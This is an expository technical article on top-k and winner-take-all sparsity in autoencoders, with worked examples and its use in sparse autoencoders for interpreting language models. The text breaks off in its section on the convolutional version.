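# Top-k and winner-take-all sparsity in autoencoders, and the useful activations they discard

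## Autoencoders, sparse codes and the two ways of choosing winners

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a second list of numbers, the code. Its decoder turns the code back into a list of the original length. Researchers build autoencoders for the code, which they hope will describe the input more usefully than the raw numbers do. They have used these codes to compress data, prepare other networks for classification and, more recently, interpret the inner workings of language models.

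Many autoencoders produce a sparse code, in which most entries are zero for any given input. One way to get such a code is to compute all the entries, keep the largest (the winners) and set the rest to zero. Top-k and winner-take-all autoencoders both do this, but they differ in which values they compare with each other. Both fix the number of winners in advance, so they can discard an entry even when it is large.

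### Encoder, decoder and dictionary

The simplest autoencoder has a single hidden layer. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, write its encoder as z = f(Px + b) and its decoder as x̂ = Wz + b′, where x is the input, x̂ is the rebuilt input, P and W are weight matrices, and b and b′ are constant offsets. The function f acts on each number separately. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one hidden unit on that input. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂.

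The decoder is linear. Each unit has one column of W, which is a direction in input space, and the decoder multiplies each column by its unit's activation and adds the results. The set of columns is called the dictionary. In an autoencoder for handwritten digits, the columns tend to look like pen strokes, so a reconstructed "7" is a few overlaid strokes of different strengths.

An autoencoder with fewer hidden units than input dimensions has to compress its input. Charte, Charte and colleagues (2018), in *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion*, call this design undercomplete and note that, with linear units, it does the same job as principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for finding the main directions of variation in data. An overcomplete autoencoder, with at least as many hidden units as input dimensions, can simply pass the input straight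 through. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) trained an unconstrained network on photographs of house numbers, and all 16 of its filters learned to copy single pixels. They had randomly deleted a fifth of the input and half of the hidden units during training, a usual precaution against trivial solutions, but the network could still rebuild the image from the remaining copies.

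Autoencoders are given more units than their input has dimensions because the world contains more kinds of thing than the input has dimensions, but only a few of them appear at once. In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues give the example of an image, which can show any of a great many objects but usually shows a handful. The same reasoning applies to the very large autoencoders built for language models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million units on the internal activations of OpenAI's GPT-4, on the assumption that a model that has learned many concepts needs many units to represent them. A sparse autoencoder used to interpret another network is usually called an SAE.

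When the dictionary has more directions than the input has dimensions, however, the code is no longer unique. Suppose the inputs have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions of length one: horizontal, vertical and diagonal. The input (1, 1) equals one part horizontal plus one part vertical. It also equals about 1.41 parts diagonal, or any of infinitely many mixtures of the three. All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, so minimizing the error doesn't determine which one to use. Preferring the code with the fewest active units selects the diagonal. If the diagonal corresponds to a feature, meaning something real in the data, then the sparse code represents that feature with one unit, while the other codes spread it over two or three.

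Sparse coding makes this preference explicit. Given a dictionary W, it looks for the code z that minimises ‖x − Wz‖² under a limit on ‖z‖₀, the number of non-zero entries in z. This number is the code's L0, and papers usually report its average over many inputs. Checking every possible set of active units quickly becomes infeasible, and even approximate searches are slow because they must run again for each input. An autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through the encoder.

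Sparse coding is older than these networks. Mallat and Zhang introduced it over an overcomplete dictionary in 1993, and Olshausen and Field proposed learning the dictionary from data in 1996. Part of the motive came from neuroscience, because simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals also respond sparsely. Competition between units has a biological counterpart too. Ngiam and colleagues point to divisive normalisation, which divides a neuron's response by the summed responses of its neighbours, so that a stronger response from one neuron reduces the others'. A winner-take-all rule is a cruder version of this. The biological support is only partial, since *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* cites evidence of both dense and sparse activity in the cortex.

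A code can also be too sparse to be useful. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an autoencoder with infinitely many units and one active unit per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible input, but its code would show nothing about how inputs resemble each other.

### Penalties and hard selection

One way to make an autoencoder's code sparse is to add a penalty to the loss, so that training balances sparsity against reconstruction error. The other is to keep only the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

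The L1 penalty is the usual choice, and it makes the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The second term is the sum of the absolute activations times a constant λ that the researcher sets. It stands in for L0, which gradient descent cannot handle directly because a count does not change smoothly. The L1 penalty removes small activations, as intended, but it also takes the same amount off all the large ones, a side effect that statisticians know from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. Suppose that a unit's direction has length one and does not overlap with any other, and that g is the positive activation that would rebuild the input best. The unit's share of the loss is then (a − g)² + λa, which is smallest at a = g − λ/2, or at zero if g is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, an activation that ought to be 0.9 comes out as 0.8, 0.5 becomes 0.4, and 0.05 becomes zero.

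Gao and colleagues checked for this shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the choice of active units, then re-optimising only the surviving values. The values tended to rise in autoencoders with an L1 penalty, as expected if the penalty had been holding them down. The corrections were smaller in those with hard selection and had no consistent direction. Even after re-optimisation, the L1 autoencoders reconstructed their inputs less accurately than those with hard selection, so shrinkage accounts for only part of the difference between the two methods.

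An older sparsity penalty compares each unit's average activation over the training data, ρ̂, with a small target ρ, say 0.2. For each unit, it adds to the loss the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between target and average, ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂)). This term is zero when the two agree and grows without limit as ρ̂ approaches 0 or 1. Makhzani and Frey say in their winner-take-all paper that the right weight for the term is hard to find, and that the formula fails for ReLU units, whose average can exceed 1. The penalty also doesn't distinguish rare activity from weak activity. A unit that takes the value 0.2 on every input meets a target of 0.2 exactly, even though it is never zero.

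Hard selection replaces the L1 penalty. The network computes all activations, keeps a fixed number of the largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, so no penalty shrinks the kept values. When selection runs separately for each input, the researcher also sets L0 directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. This comparison is still standard, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, presents L1 and top-k in these terms. It also identifies dead units as a drawback of selection. A unit learns only when its activation is kept, so a unit that is no longer selected stops learning and may never be selected again.

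### Sparse for each input, or sparse for each unit

"Sparse" has two meanings here. The table below shows invented activations of five units, A to E, on four inputs, before any selection.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| x4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each row is the code for one input. Population sparsity means that few units are active on any one input, so each row has few non-zero entries. The four rows have L0 values of 4, 2, 5 and 3, which average 3.5. Each column shows one unit's activations across the inputs. Lifetime sparsity means that any one unit is active on few inputs, so each column has few non-zero entries. Unit A is active on all four inputs, while units D and E are each active on two.

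The average is the same for both kinds of sparsity, because the rows and columns contain the same 14 non-zero entries out of 20. But neither kind implies the other, because the entries can be spread evenly over the rows and unevenly over the columns, or the reverse. With 100 inputs and 100 units, for example, one unit could be active on every input while the other 99 are never active. Each row then has only one non-zero entry, but that one unit is never off. Alternatively, all 100 units could be active on the same input and on no other. Each unit is then active on only 1 per cent of inputs, but that one input has a completely dense code. In both cases, 100 of the 10,000 entries are non-zero.

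*Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a study of the visual cortex, applies the same sparseness formula both to one model cell across many images and to 256 cells for one image. It notes that the two measures correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes.

Ngiam and colleagues thought that a third property, high dispersal, would close the gap. It means that the mean squared activation is roughly the same for every unit. If rows have many zeros and no unit is more active than the rest, they argue, the zeros must spread evenly over the columns, and lifetime sparsity follows. The argument is plausible but can fail, because units with the same mean square can be active on very different numbers of inputs. Suppose one unit takes the value 0.1 on each of 100 inputs, and each of 100 further units takes the value 1 on one input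 of its own. All 101 units have a mean square of 0.01 and every input activates just two of them, but the first unit is always on. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) also notes that high dispersal does not guarantee few activations per unit. Its own definition is much stricter, requiring that every unit be active on the same number of inputs and that each input activate exactly one unit.

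Most methods target either population or lifetime sparsity and do not control the other. *Unsupervised Deep Feature Extraction for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2015) places sparse coding under population sparsity and sparse autoencoders, which at that time mostly used the KL penalty, under lifetime sparsity. That penalty depends only on column averages, so Makhzani and Frey object that it does not guarantee a sparse code for each input.

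Hard selection can be applied per input or per unit. Per-input top-k keeps the k largest activations for each input. The per-unit k per cent rule, also known as winner-take-all lifetime sparsity, keeps the largest k per cent of each unit's activations across a batch of inputs.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, describes both as ways of allocating a limited number of non-zero entries in a table of inputs (rows) and units (columns), with the aim of reducing the reconstruction error as much as possible. Selection along rows allows the same number of non-zero entries for every input, and selection along columns can do the same for every unit. Both methods keep the largest entries, on the assumption that these contribute most to the reconstruction. Ayonrinde calls this a heuristic. It can fail when dictionary directions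 overlap, because a large activation may then duplicate what another unit already supplies.

The more obvious problem is that every row or column keeps the same number of activations, whatever their sizes. In the table, 0.6 is the fourth-largest value in row x1, while 0.5 is the largest in row x2. Similarly, the smallest value in unit A's column, 0.2, is twice the second-largest in unit D's. A fixed count selects by rank alone, so it can set a substantial activation to zero, which is called truncation, and keep a trivial one elsewhere. If the directions have length one and are orthogonal, zeroing an activation a adds a² to the squared error. Zeroing the 0.6 in row x1 therefore adds 0.36, which is 144 times the 0.0025 added by zeroing the 0.05 in row x2.

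That arithmetic holds for a finished dictionary. During training, the network can adapt to the rule, and other units may learn to represent what the discarded ones would have. Reconstruction error is also only a proxy for what people want from a code, which may be a good classifier, a readable account of a language model or features that still hold on new data. A fixed count keeps the same number of activations however large the discarded ones are, and it remains an open question what is lost and whether the loss matters for any of those uses.

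## Keeping the k largest units for each input

Makhzani and Frey designed the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013 to find out how much sparsity can achieve by itself. Sparse networks at the time combined sparsity with special activation functions, random sampling and various penalties, which made it hard to tell which technique improved the results. Makhzani and Frey removed the other techniques, leaving linear hidden units, a loss that contains only the reconstruction error, and one nonlinear step that keeps the k largest activations.

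### The algorithm

The encoder and the decoder share a single weight matrix W, whose columns are the dictionary directions. For each input x, training goes through five steps:

1. Compute all the activations, z = Wᵀx + b. Each one is the inner product of the input with one direction, plus an offset.
2. Find the set Γ of the k largest activations.
3. Set every activation outside Γ to zero.
4. Decode what remains, x̂ = Wz + b′, and compute the error ‖x − x̂‖².
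5. Send the gradient of the error back through the units in Γ only, and update their weights.

In step 5, the gradient for a kept activation zᵢ is 2wᵢᵀ(x̂ − x), where wᵢ is the unit's direction. The gradient for a discarded activation is zero, so the unit's direction does not change, even if the unit would have reduced the error more than one of the kept units. The gradient can therefore be used to improve the units in Γ, but not to determine whether Γ was the right choice.

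With k = 2, the rule has this effect on the four invented inputs x1 to x4:

| Input | Kept | Discarded | Squared activation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.85 of 2.30 |
| x2 | 0.5, 0.05 | none | 0 of 0.25 |
| x3 | 0.4, 0.35 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.06 of 0.34 |
| x4 | 0.75, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 of 0.66 |

Input x1 loses 37 per cent of its squared activation, while x2 keeps an activation of only 0.05. If the directions have unit length and are orthogonal, keeping x1's 0.7 instead of x2's 0.05 would cut the total error by 0.4875 with the same number of active units. The rule doesn't allow this exchange because it ranks activations separately for each input.

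The k largest values can be found by sorting, or by raising a threshold until only k values remain above it, which Makhzani and Frey suggest for parallel hardware. Per-input top-k is therefore a threshold that changes with the input. It lies between 0.7 and 0.8 for x1 and below 0.05 for x2.

The version now common in language-model research differs in small ways. Gao and colleagues give the encoder its own weights, subtract a learned offset from the input before encoding, and add it back after decoding. Their code also replaces negative activations with zero, but this made no visible difference to training because the k largest activations are almost always positive.

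### Why one pass can find the right units

The encoder compares the input with each direction separately. This is enough when the directions are orthogonal, but in an overcomplete dictionary they overlap, so a unit can have a large activation only because its direction resembles that of another unit whose feature is present. Makhzani and Frey link their network to iterative thresholding with inversion, an older sparse coding algorithm, to explain why picking the largest activations can still work.

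That algorithm takes a fixed dictionary W and an input x and searches for a sparse code z with x = Wz. It starts from z = 0 and alternates between two steps. The first, support estimation, computes z + Wᵀ(x − Wz), which adds to z the inner product of each dictionary direction with the residual x − Wz, and picks the k largest entries. The second, inversion, uses least squares to find the values of those k units that best reconstruct x. If the first choice of units was wrong, the new residual can show which units are missing, and the next round can correct the choice.

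Because the search starts from zero, its first support estimate is the k largest entries of Wᵀx. The k-sparse encoder computes the same thing, apart from the offset. If z₀ is the true sparse code, then Wᵀx = WᵀWz₀ = z₀ + Hz₀, where H = WᵀW − I contains the overlaps between different directions. Hz₀ acts like noise added to the true code. Later rounds of the older algorithm reduce this noise, but the autoencoder stops after the first. It also replaces the exact least-squares step with a single gradient step that adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together.

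The two-dimensional dictionary of horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions shows how the first round can go wrong. Suppose an input is 1 part horizontal and 0.2 parts vertical. Its inner products with the three directions are 1, 0.2 and, for the diagonal, about 0.85. With k = 2, the rule selects horizontal and diagonal and leaves out vertical. Further rounds don't help here, because 0.8 parts horizontal and 0.28 parts diagonal rebuild the input exactly.

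The outcome depends on how much the directions overlap. Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute inner product between any two different directions of length one. It is 0 for orthogonal directions, 1 if the dictionary contains a duplicate and about 0.71 in the example. Makhzani and Frey's Theorem 3.1 uses it to state when one round is enough. Suppose that x = Wz exactly, where z has k non-zero coefficients, all positive and sorted so that z₁ is the largest and z_k the smallest. If

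kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁),

then the k largest entries of Wᵀx belong to the right units.

The proof compares the worst case for a right unit with the best case for a wrong one. A right unit's activation is its own coefficient, which is at least z_k, plus the overlaps with the other active units. Each overlap can subtract at most μz₁ and there are fewer than k of them, so the activation is at least z_k − kμz₁. A wrong unit has no coefficient of its own, so its activation is the sum of at most k overlaps of at most μz₁ each and cannot exceed kμz₁. The right units have the largest activations if z_k − kμz₁ is at least kμz₁, which rearranges to the condition above.

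With k = 3 and coefficients of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.3, so the theorem allows a coherence of up to 0.1, meaning that any two directions must be at least 84 degrees from parallel. If the smallest coefficient is 0.2 instead of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.033, or 88 degrees. At a coherence of 0.1, overlaps could then lower the weak unit's activation to 0.02 and raise a wrong unit's to 0.2, though the units with the two large coefficients would still be kept. Small true coefficients are the first at risk, and the risk grows with the size of the others.

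The theorem is too strict to account for the networks that Makhzani and Frey trained. Their digit images have 784 pixels and their autoencoder had 1,000 units. By the Welch bound, the coherence of 1,000 directions in 784 dimensions is at least about 0.017. At k = 25, the condition then requires the smallest coefficient to be at least 83 per cent of the largest, and at k = 40 no set of coefficients satisfies it. Yet both settings produced good features. The proof assumes that every overlap is as large as possible and has the least helpful sign, whereas real overlaps vary in size and partly cancel.

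Makhzani and Frey also argue that because selection finds the right units once training has converged, the dictionary must be sufficiently incoherent. This does not follow, since the theorem shows that incoherence is sufficient for finding the right units, not that it is necessary. Low error also doesn't show that selection found the right units, as the diagonal example illustrates.

Sparse coding that runs a full search for each input protects small coefficients better. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) restates a guarantee for coding with an L1 penalty that requires only k < (1 + 1/μ)/3. For k = 3, any coherence μ below 0.125 is enough, however much larger one coefficient is than another. If the input contains noise of size at most ν and the penalty weight is set to match, each estimated coefficient is within 7.5ν of the true one, so noise can still hide a small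 coefficient.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear layer and a nonlinearity cannot recover every possible sparse code if there are more units than input dimensions. This is compatible with Theorem 3.1, which covers only favourable dictionaries and coefficients.

More recent experiments suggest that the main weakness of SAEs in practice is the dictionary they learn, rather than the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared SAEs with input-by-input sparse coding on problems with known true codes, in which 3 to 10 of the 50 to 200 true variables were active. The SAEs recovered the codes much less well, even when the inputs had enough dimensions for exact recovery to be possible in theory. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with an iterative search over the same dictionary did not close the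 gap to a method that also learned its own dictionary. On this evidence, no method of selecting units could make up for the poor directions the SAEs had learned.

### How many units to keep

Makhzani and Frey tested several values of k on two image datasets, MNIST and small NORB. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The small NORB test set has 24,300 images of toys in five categories: animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. They trained each autoencoder without labels, froze it and then trained a logistic regression classifier on its codes. They used the classifier's error rate to measure how useful the codes were.

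| Dataset | Hidden units | k | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 10 | 2.10% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 25 | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 40 | 1.54% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 75 | 9.5% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 150 | 8.6% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 200 | 10.4% |

Error was lowest at the middle value of k on both datasets, with 2.5 per cent of the units active on MNIST and 3.75 per cent on NORB. On MNIST, the difference between k = 25 and k = 40 is 19 images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance, but the difference of 75 images between k = 25 and k = 10 is less likely to be. The classifier also received more than k activations per image, because Makhzani and Frey found that keeping extra units at test time helped slightly.

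The learned filters may explain why an intermediate k worked best. With k = 100 on MNIST, each unit represented a very local piece of a digit. Makhzani and Frey considered these pieces too primitive for a linear classifier to combine, though possibly useful as a starting point for a deeper network. At k = 40, fewer units were available to reconstruct each image, and the filters became longer strokes. At k = 10, the filters were so global that they no longer divided a digit into parts.

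Each value of k produced a different set of filters, so the higher error at k = 10 may come from discarding useful activations, learning worse filters, or both. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) similarly links a very low L0 to damaged features in SAEs trained on language models.

When the codes were used unchanged, the best k-sparse codes gave lower classification errors than those of the other unsupervised methods compared. On MNIST, the closest competitor, an autoencoder trained with random deletions in both its input and its hidden layer, had an error of 1.60 per cent. On NORB, a denoising autoencoder reached 9.5 per cent. The advantage largely disappeared when Makhzani and Frey used the autoencoders only to initialise a classifier and then trained all its weights with labels. The deeper k-sparse network then reached 0.97 per cent on MNIST and 7.4 per cent on NORB, compared with 0.85 and 7.0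 per cent for a network initialised by an autoencoder with random deletion of hidden units.

### Units that never win

Another drawback of a small k is that it can produce dead units during training. When Makhzani and Frey set k to 15 on MNIST, individual units tended to specialize in groups of similar images in the first few passes through the data. Those units kept being selected, and each selection strengthened them. The remaining units received no gradient and became dead.

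Their remedy was to start with a large k. For a target of 15, they started at k = 100, so that every unit had a good chance of being selected, and lowered k linearly over the first half of training. They held it at 15 for the second half, by which time all the units had learned something and could compete for selection.

Dead units became a much larger problem in SAEs for language models. Gao and colleagues count a unit as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens (words or word fragments). Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the units in one of their test autoencoders died. Dead units take up memory and computation, and they make the reconstruction worse because fewer units are left to represent the input. Other kinds of autoencoder have dead units too. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million units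 were alive. With countermeasures, Gao and colleagues' own L1 autoencoders had no more dead units than their top-k ones.

Gao and colleagues used two remedies together. They initialised each unit's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder column, so that the unit responded from the start to inputs it could help reconstruct. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which gives dead units a gradient by training them to reconstruct the error left by the live units, e = x − x̂. The method takes the dead units with the largest activations, typically 512 of them, and decodes those activations into an estimate ê of the error. It then adds ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. AuxK adds about 10 per cent to the computation. In the autoencoder with 16 million units, only 7 per cent were dead.

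AuxK remains in use, including in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which adapts it to selection across several layers of a model at once. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that in the language model Qwen3-8B, SAEs with a standard encoder and no auxiliary loss had 61 to 83 per cent dead units, depending on the layer. With the loss, almost none were dead, but those runs used a dictionary four times as large, so the comparison is not exact.

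Even with AuxK, the smallest values of k can leave some units dead. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained top-k SAEs on GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, with k from 16 to 256 and between 2,048 and 16,384 units. Sparser codes needed more data to revive dead units, especially in large dictionaries, and some of the sparsest runs never revived them all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a partial explanation from artificial data. It tested SAEs that fix the average number of active units over a batch and found more dead units at an L0 of 15, despite an auxiliary loss. Those units were still active occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

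The number of units that die also depends on the data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs with the same settings on many kinds of model. Almost no units died on the language model GPT-2, while 72 per cent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to input dimensions that have a large, nearly constant value. A unit's activation before selection is the sum of a constant part, wᵢ · μ̄, where μ̄ is the average input, and a part that varies from input to input, wᵢ · (x − μ̄). If the average is large, the constant part determines which units are selected. Units that point away from the average are negative on every input. Units that point only weakly towards it are positive, but their activations are always smaller than those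 of units that point strongly towards it, so they are never selected.

Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by γ, the length of the average input divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a randomly initialised SAE with n units, tested on N inputs, they derive

share always negative = Φ(−C/γ),

share never among the k largest ≈ Φ(t − C/γ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, C is about 4.26 for N = 100,000, and t is the point below which a fraction 1 − k/n of a normal distribution lies. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is about 2.42. At γ = 3, the formulas predict that 8 per cent of units are always negative and 84 per cent are never selected. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, they predict 39 and 98 per cent. Most of the never-selected units would have been active on some input without the limit of k active units. Across 454 combinations of model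 and layer, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for never-selected units.

This explains why AuxK works on some models and fails on others. Simon and colleagues found that it speeds up the recovery of units that are positive but always lose. Units that are always negative recover only as the SAE's input offset learns the average, which can take a prohibitive amount of training when γ is high. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) notes that if the implementation of the auxiliary loss replaces negative activations with zero, these units receive no gradient from it either. Letting a small part of each negative value through restored the gradient in a synthetic check, but that doesn't establish that such units go on to learn useful features.

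Subtracting the average input before training is simpler. Simon and colleagues found that this step alone reduced the share of units dead at initialisation from 98 to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3, without an auxiliary loss. A few layers kept some dead units because their inputs varied in only a small number of directions, so units pointing in other directions could not be among the k largest. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports the same pattern in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where SAEs trained on activations with fewer effective dimensions had more dead units. Its remedy is to initialise the SAE's directions within the part of the space that the data occupy.

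### The case for top-k in language models

Top-k autoencoders became prominent again when Gao and colleagues used them to build SAEs large enough for GPT-4. The method avoided shrinkage, and they did not have to search again for λ at each size. It also made SAEs of different sizes easier to compare, because they could all have the same L0.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, top-k SAEs with 32,768 units had lower reconstruction error than the L1 baseline at the same L0, and about the same error as gated SAEs, which compute whether a unit is active separately from how active it is. The advantage over L1 grew with the number of units. Gao and colleagues also replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its predictions worsened. Top-k did better on this test than the alternatives, even when the reconstruction errors were equal. Still, with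 reconstructions from the SAE with 16 million units, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

Gao and colleagues also argued that top-k makes units easier to interpret because it clamps small activations to zero. Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at a random sample of the texts that activate it. If many of those activations are weak and have little to do with the unit's main subject, the sample looks incoherent. Removing them makes the sample more coherent.

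Gao and colleagues compared top-k and L1 SAEs using Neuron to Graph, an automated method that describes each unit by short patterns of tokens, with wildcards where the exact token does not matter. Recall is the share of a unit's actual activations that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted activations that actually occur. Recall for top-k SAEs was more than 1.5 times that for L1 SAEs with the same number of units and a similar L0. Precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the L1 figure. Gao and colleagues infer that top-k units have fewer spurious activations.

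The result is consistent with that reading but doesn't establish it. A short token pattern can't capture an activation that depends on wider context, so deleting such an activation raises recall whether it was noise or a weak but real sign of the feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that units that drop out when an adjective makes a prompt more specific had slightly lower interpretability scores than other units, but it similarly warns against concluding that they were less relevant. Top-k also selects by rank, so it removes weak activations only on inputs that have enough stronger ones.

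Later work has largely upheld the comparison with L1. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) finds significant differences between L1 and top-k SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, and suggests worse reconstruction and shrinkage as possible causes. *AbsTopK* (2025) offers a theoretical reason, showing that each type of encoder performs one step of an optimisation method for sparse coding and that the type of penalty determines the activation function. An ordinary rectifier corresponds to an L1 penalty with a weight close to zero, while top-k corresponds to a constraint on L0.

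The advantages over L1 do not depend on giving every input the same number of active units. Gao and colleagues thought that doing so was probably not optimal and would have preferred to fix only the average. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the JumpReLU activation function instead of top-k for its SAEs on Qwen3 models. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit, so the number of active units can change from token to token. The paper cites earlier comparisons in which JumpReLU did slightly better than top-k.

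## Keeping each unit's largest activations across a batch

Per-input top-k keeps only the k largest activations for each input, and some units are never among them. Makhzani and Frey's winner-take-all autoencoder (2015) avoids this by comparing each unit's activations only with the same unit's activations on other inputs in the batch. A unit that responds weakly to every input therefore still keeps its strongest responses.

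### The algorithm

The encoder usually has several ReLU layers, and the decoder is a single linear layer. The network trains on one batch of inputs at a time, and Makhzani and Frey used batches of 100. Encoding a batch gives a table with one row per input and one column per unit. In each column, the network keeps the largest k per cent of the values and sets the rest to zero. Decoding and training then work as in the k-sparse autoencoder, with gradients passing only through the kept values.

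When two reviewers of the paper asked how much computation the sorting takes, Makhzani and Frey replied that it takes about N·B·log B operations for N units and a batch of B inputs, which is negligible next to the matrix multiplications. With 2,000 units and 100 images of digits, each with 784 pixels, sorting takes about 1.3 million comparisons, compared with 157 million multiplications for one encoder layer.

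The rule in effect gives each unit its own threshold, which changes from batch to batch. Makhzani and Frey treat the batch as a sample of the whole dataset, so the threshold estimates the value that the unit exceeds on k per cent of all inputs. They apply the rule only during training.

Suppose the four invented inputs x1 to x4 form one batch and k is 25, so each of the five units keeps one value in four. Units A, B, C and D all have their largest value on x1, and unit E has its largest on x3.

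| Input | Kept | Discarded | Squared activation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | none | 0 of 2.30 |
| x2 | none | 0.5, 0.05 | 0.25 of 0.25 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0.35, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.18 of 0.34 |
| x4 | none | 0.75, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.66 of 0.66 |

The code for x1 is hardly sparse, with four of the five units active. The codes for x2 and x4 are empty, so the decoder outputs only its constant offset for both. Input x4 loses an activation of 0.75, the third-largest value in the table, because unit A responded more strongly to x1. Unit E keeps an activation of 0.4. If the directions have unit length and are orthogonal, keeping A's 0.75 instead of E's 0.4 would reduce the squared error by about 0.40, but then A would have two winners and E none.

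### What the rule guarantees

The rule gives every unit a training signal because each unit keeps some activations in every batch, however small k is. Makhzani and Frey say they could train all the units even when each kept only 1 per cent of its activations. Their k-sparse autoencoder had needed a schedule that lowered k gradually. They credit this difference with letting them train larger networks.

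One exception is a ReLU unit that is negative on all 100 inputs in a batch, which has only zeros to keep and so receives no gradient. A reviewer came close to identifying this problem after noticing that some feature maps in the paper's illustrations were entirely black, and suggested stating that a filter must be active to be updated. Makhzani and Frey did not address the problem in their reply. For the same reason, ranking each unit's activations across a batch would not revive the always-negative units that Simon and colleagues later studied in SAEs.

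The rule fixes the average number of non-zero values per input at k per cent of the number of units, but sets no maximum or minimum for a single input. With 2,000 units and k at 5, a batch of 100 images has 10,000 non-zero values, or 100 per image on average, but one image could have any number from 0 to 2,000. Empty codes are much less likely with 2,000 units than with five. Makhzani and Frey don't report how widely the number varied between images.

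Controlling both kinds of sparsity is possible but restrictive. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* trains the network to match a target code for each input, in which one unit is on and all the others are off, however strongly they respond. The algorithm chooses the unit with the largest activation after subtracting a handicap from each. A unit's handicap grows every time it is chosen, so that all units end up with equal numbers of inputs. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, a classifier using these features was right 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for Ngiam and colleagues' sparse filtering.

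### Dependence on the batch

Because each unit keeps only its largest activations across the batch, an input's code depends on which other inputs are in the batch. If x1 had been replaced by an input that left unit A inactive, A would have kept its activation of 0.75 on x4. During training, the same image can therefore have a different code each time it appears in a batch.

Some of this variation is sampling noise. Suppose a feature appears in 5 per cent of images, one unit represents it, and k is 5. A random batch of 100 contains five images with the feature on average, but exactly five in just 18 per cent of batches. In 38 per cent of batches there are more than five, and the rule discards the unit's responses to some of them. In the other 44 per cent there are fewer, and the rule also keeps the unit's strongest responses to something else. Larger batches reduce this problem. The standard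 deviation of the count is 44 per cent of its average in batches of 100, but 4 per cent in batches of 10,000.

A larger batch does not help when the feature's true frequency differs from k. A feature that appears in 30 per cent of images loses five out of six occurrences at k = 5, whatever the batch size. A feature that appears in one image in a thousand is absent from 90 per cent of batches of 100, and in those batches its unit can be trained on five images that don't contain it. In a batch of 10,000, the feature appears about ten times, but the unit keeps 500 activations. The rule therefore suits features that occur in about k per cent of images, and training with it probably pushes units towards such features.

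Makhzani and Frey described the target percentage as the only hyperparameter, a setting the researcher has to choose. A reviewer objected that the learning rate, the initialisation and the number of units are hyperparameters too. Batch size is another, because it determines how many activations a given percentage keeps and how much the sample varies from batch to batch.

### The convolutional version

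A fully connected autoencoder wastes units on images, because it needs a separate unit for the same edge or nose at every position. A convolutional autoencoder slides a small filter across the image and records the filter's response at each position in a grid called a feature map. The filter represents a pattern, and the map records where in the image that pattern appears. In Makhzani and Frey's version, the encoder typically has two or more layers of small filters, for example 5 × 5 pixels, and the decoder has one layer of larger filters, for example 11 × 11.

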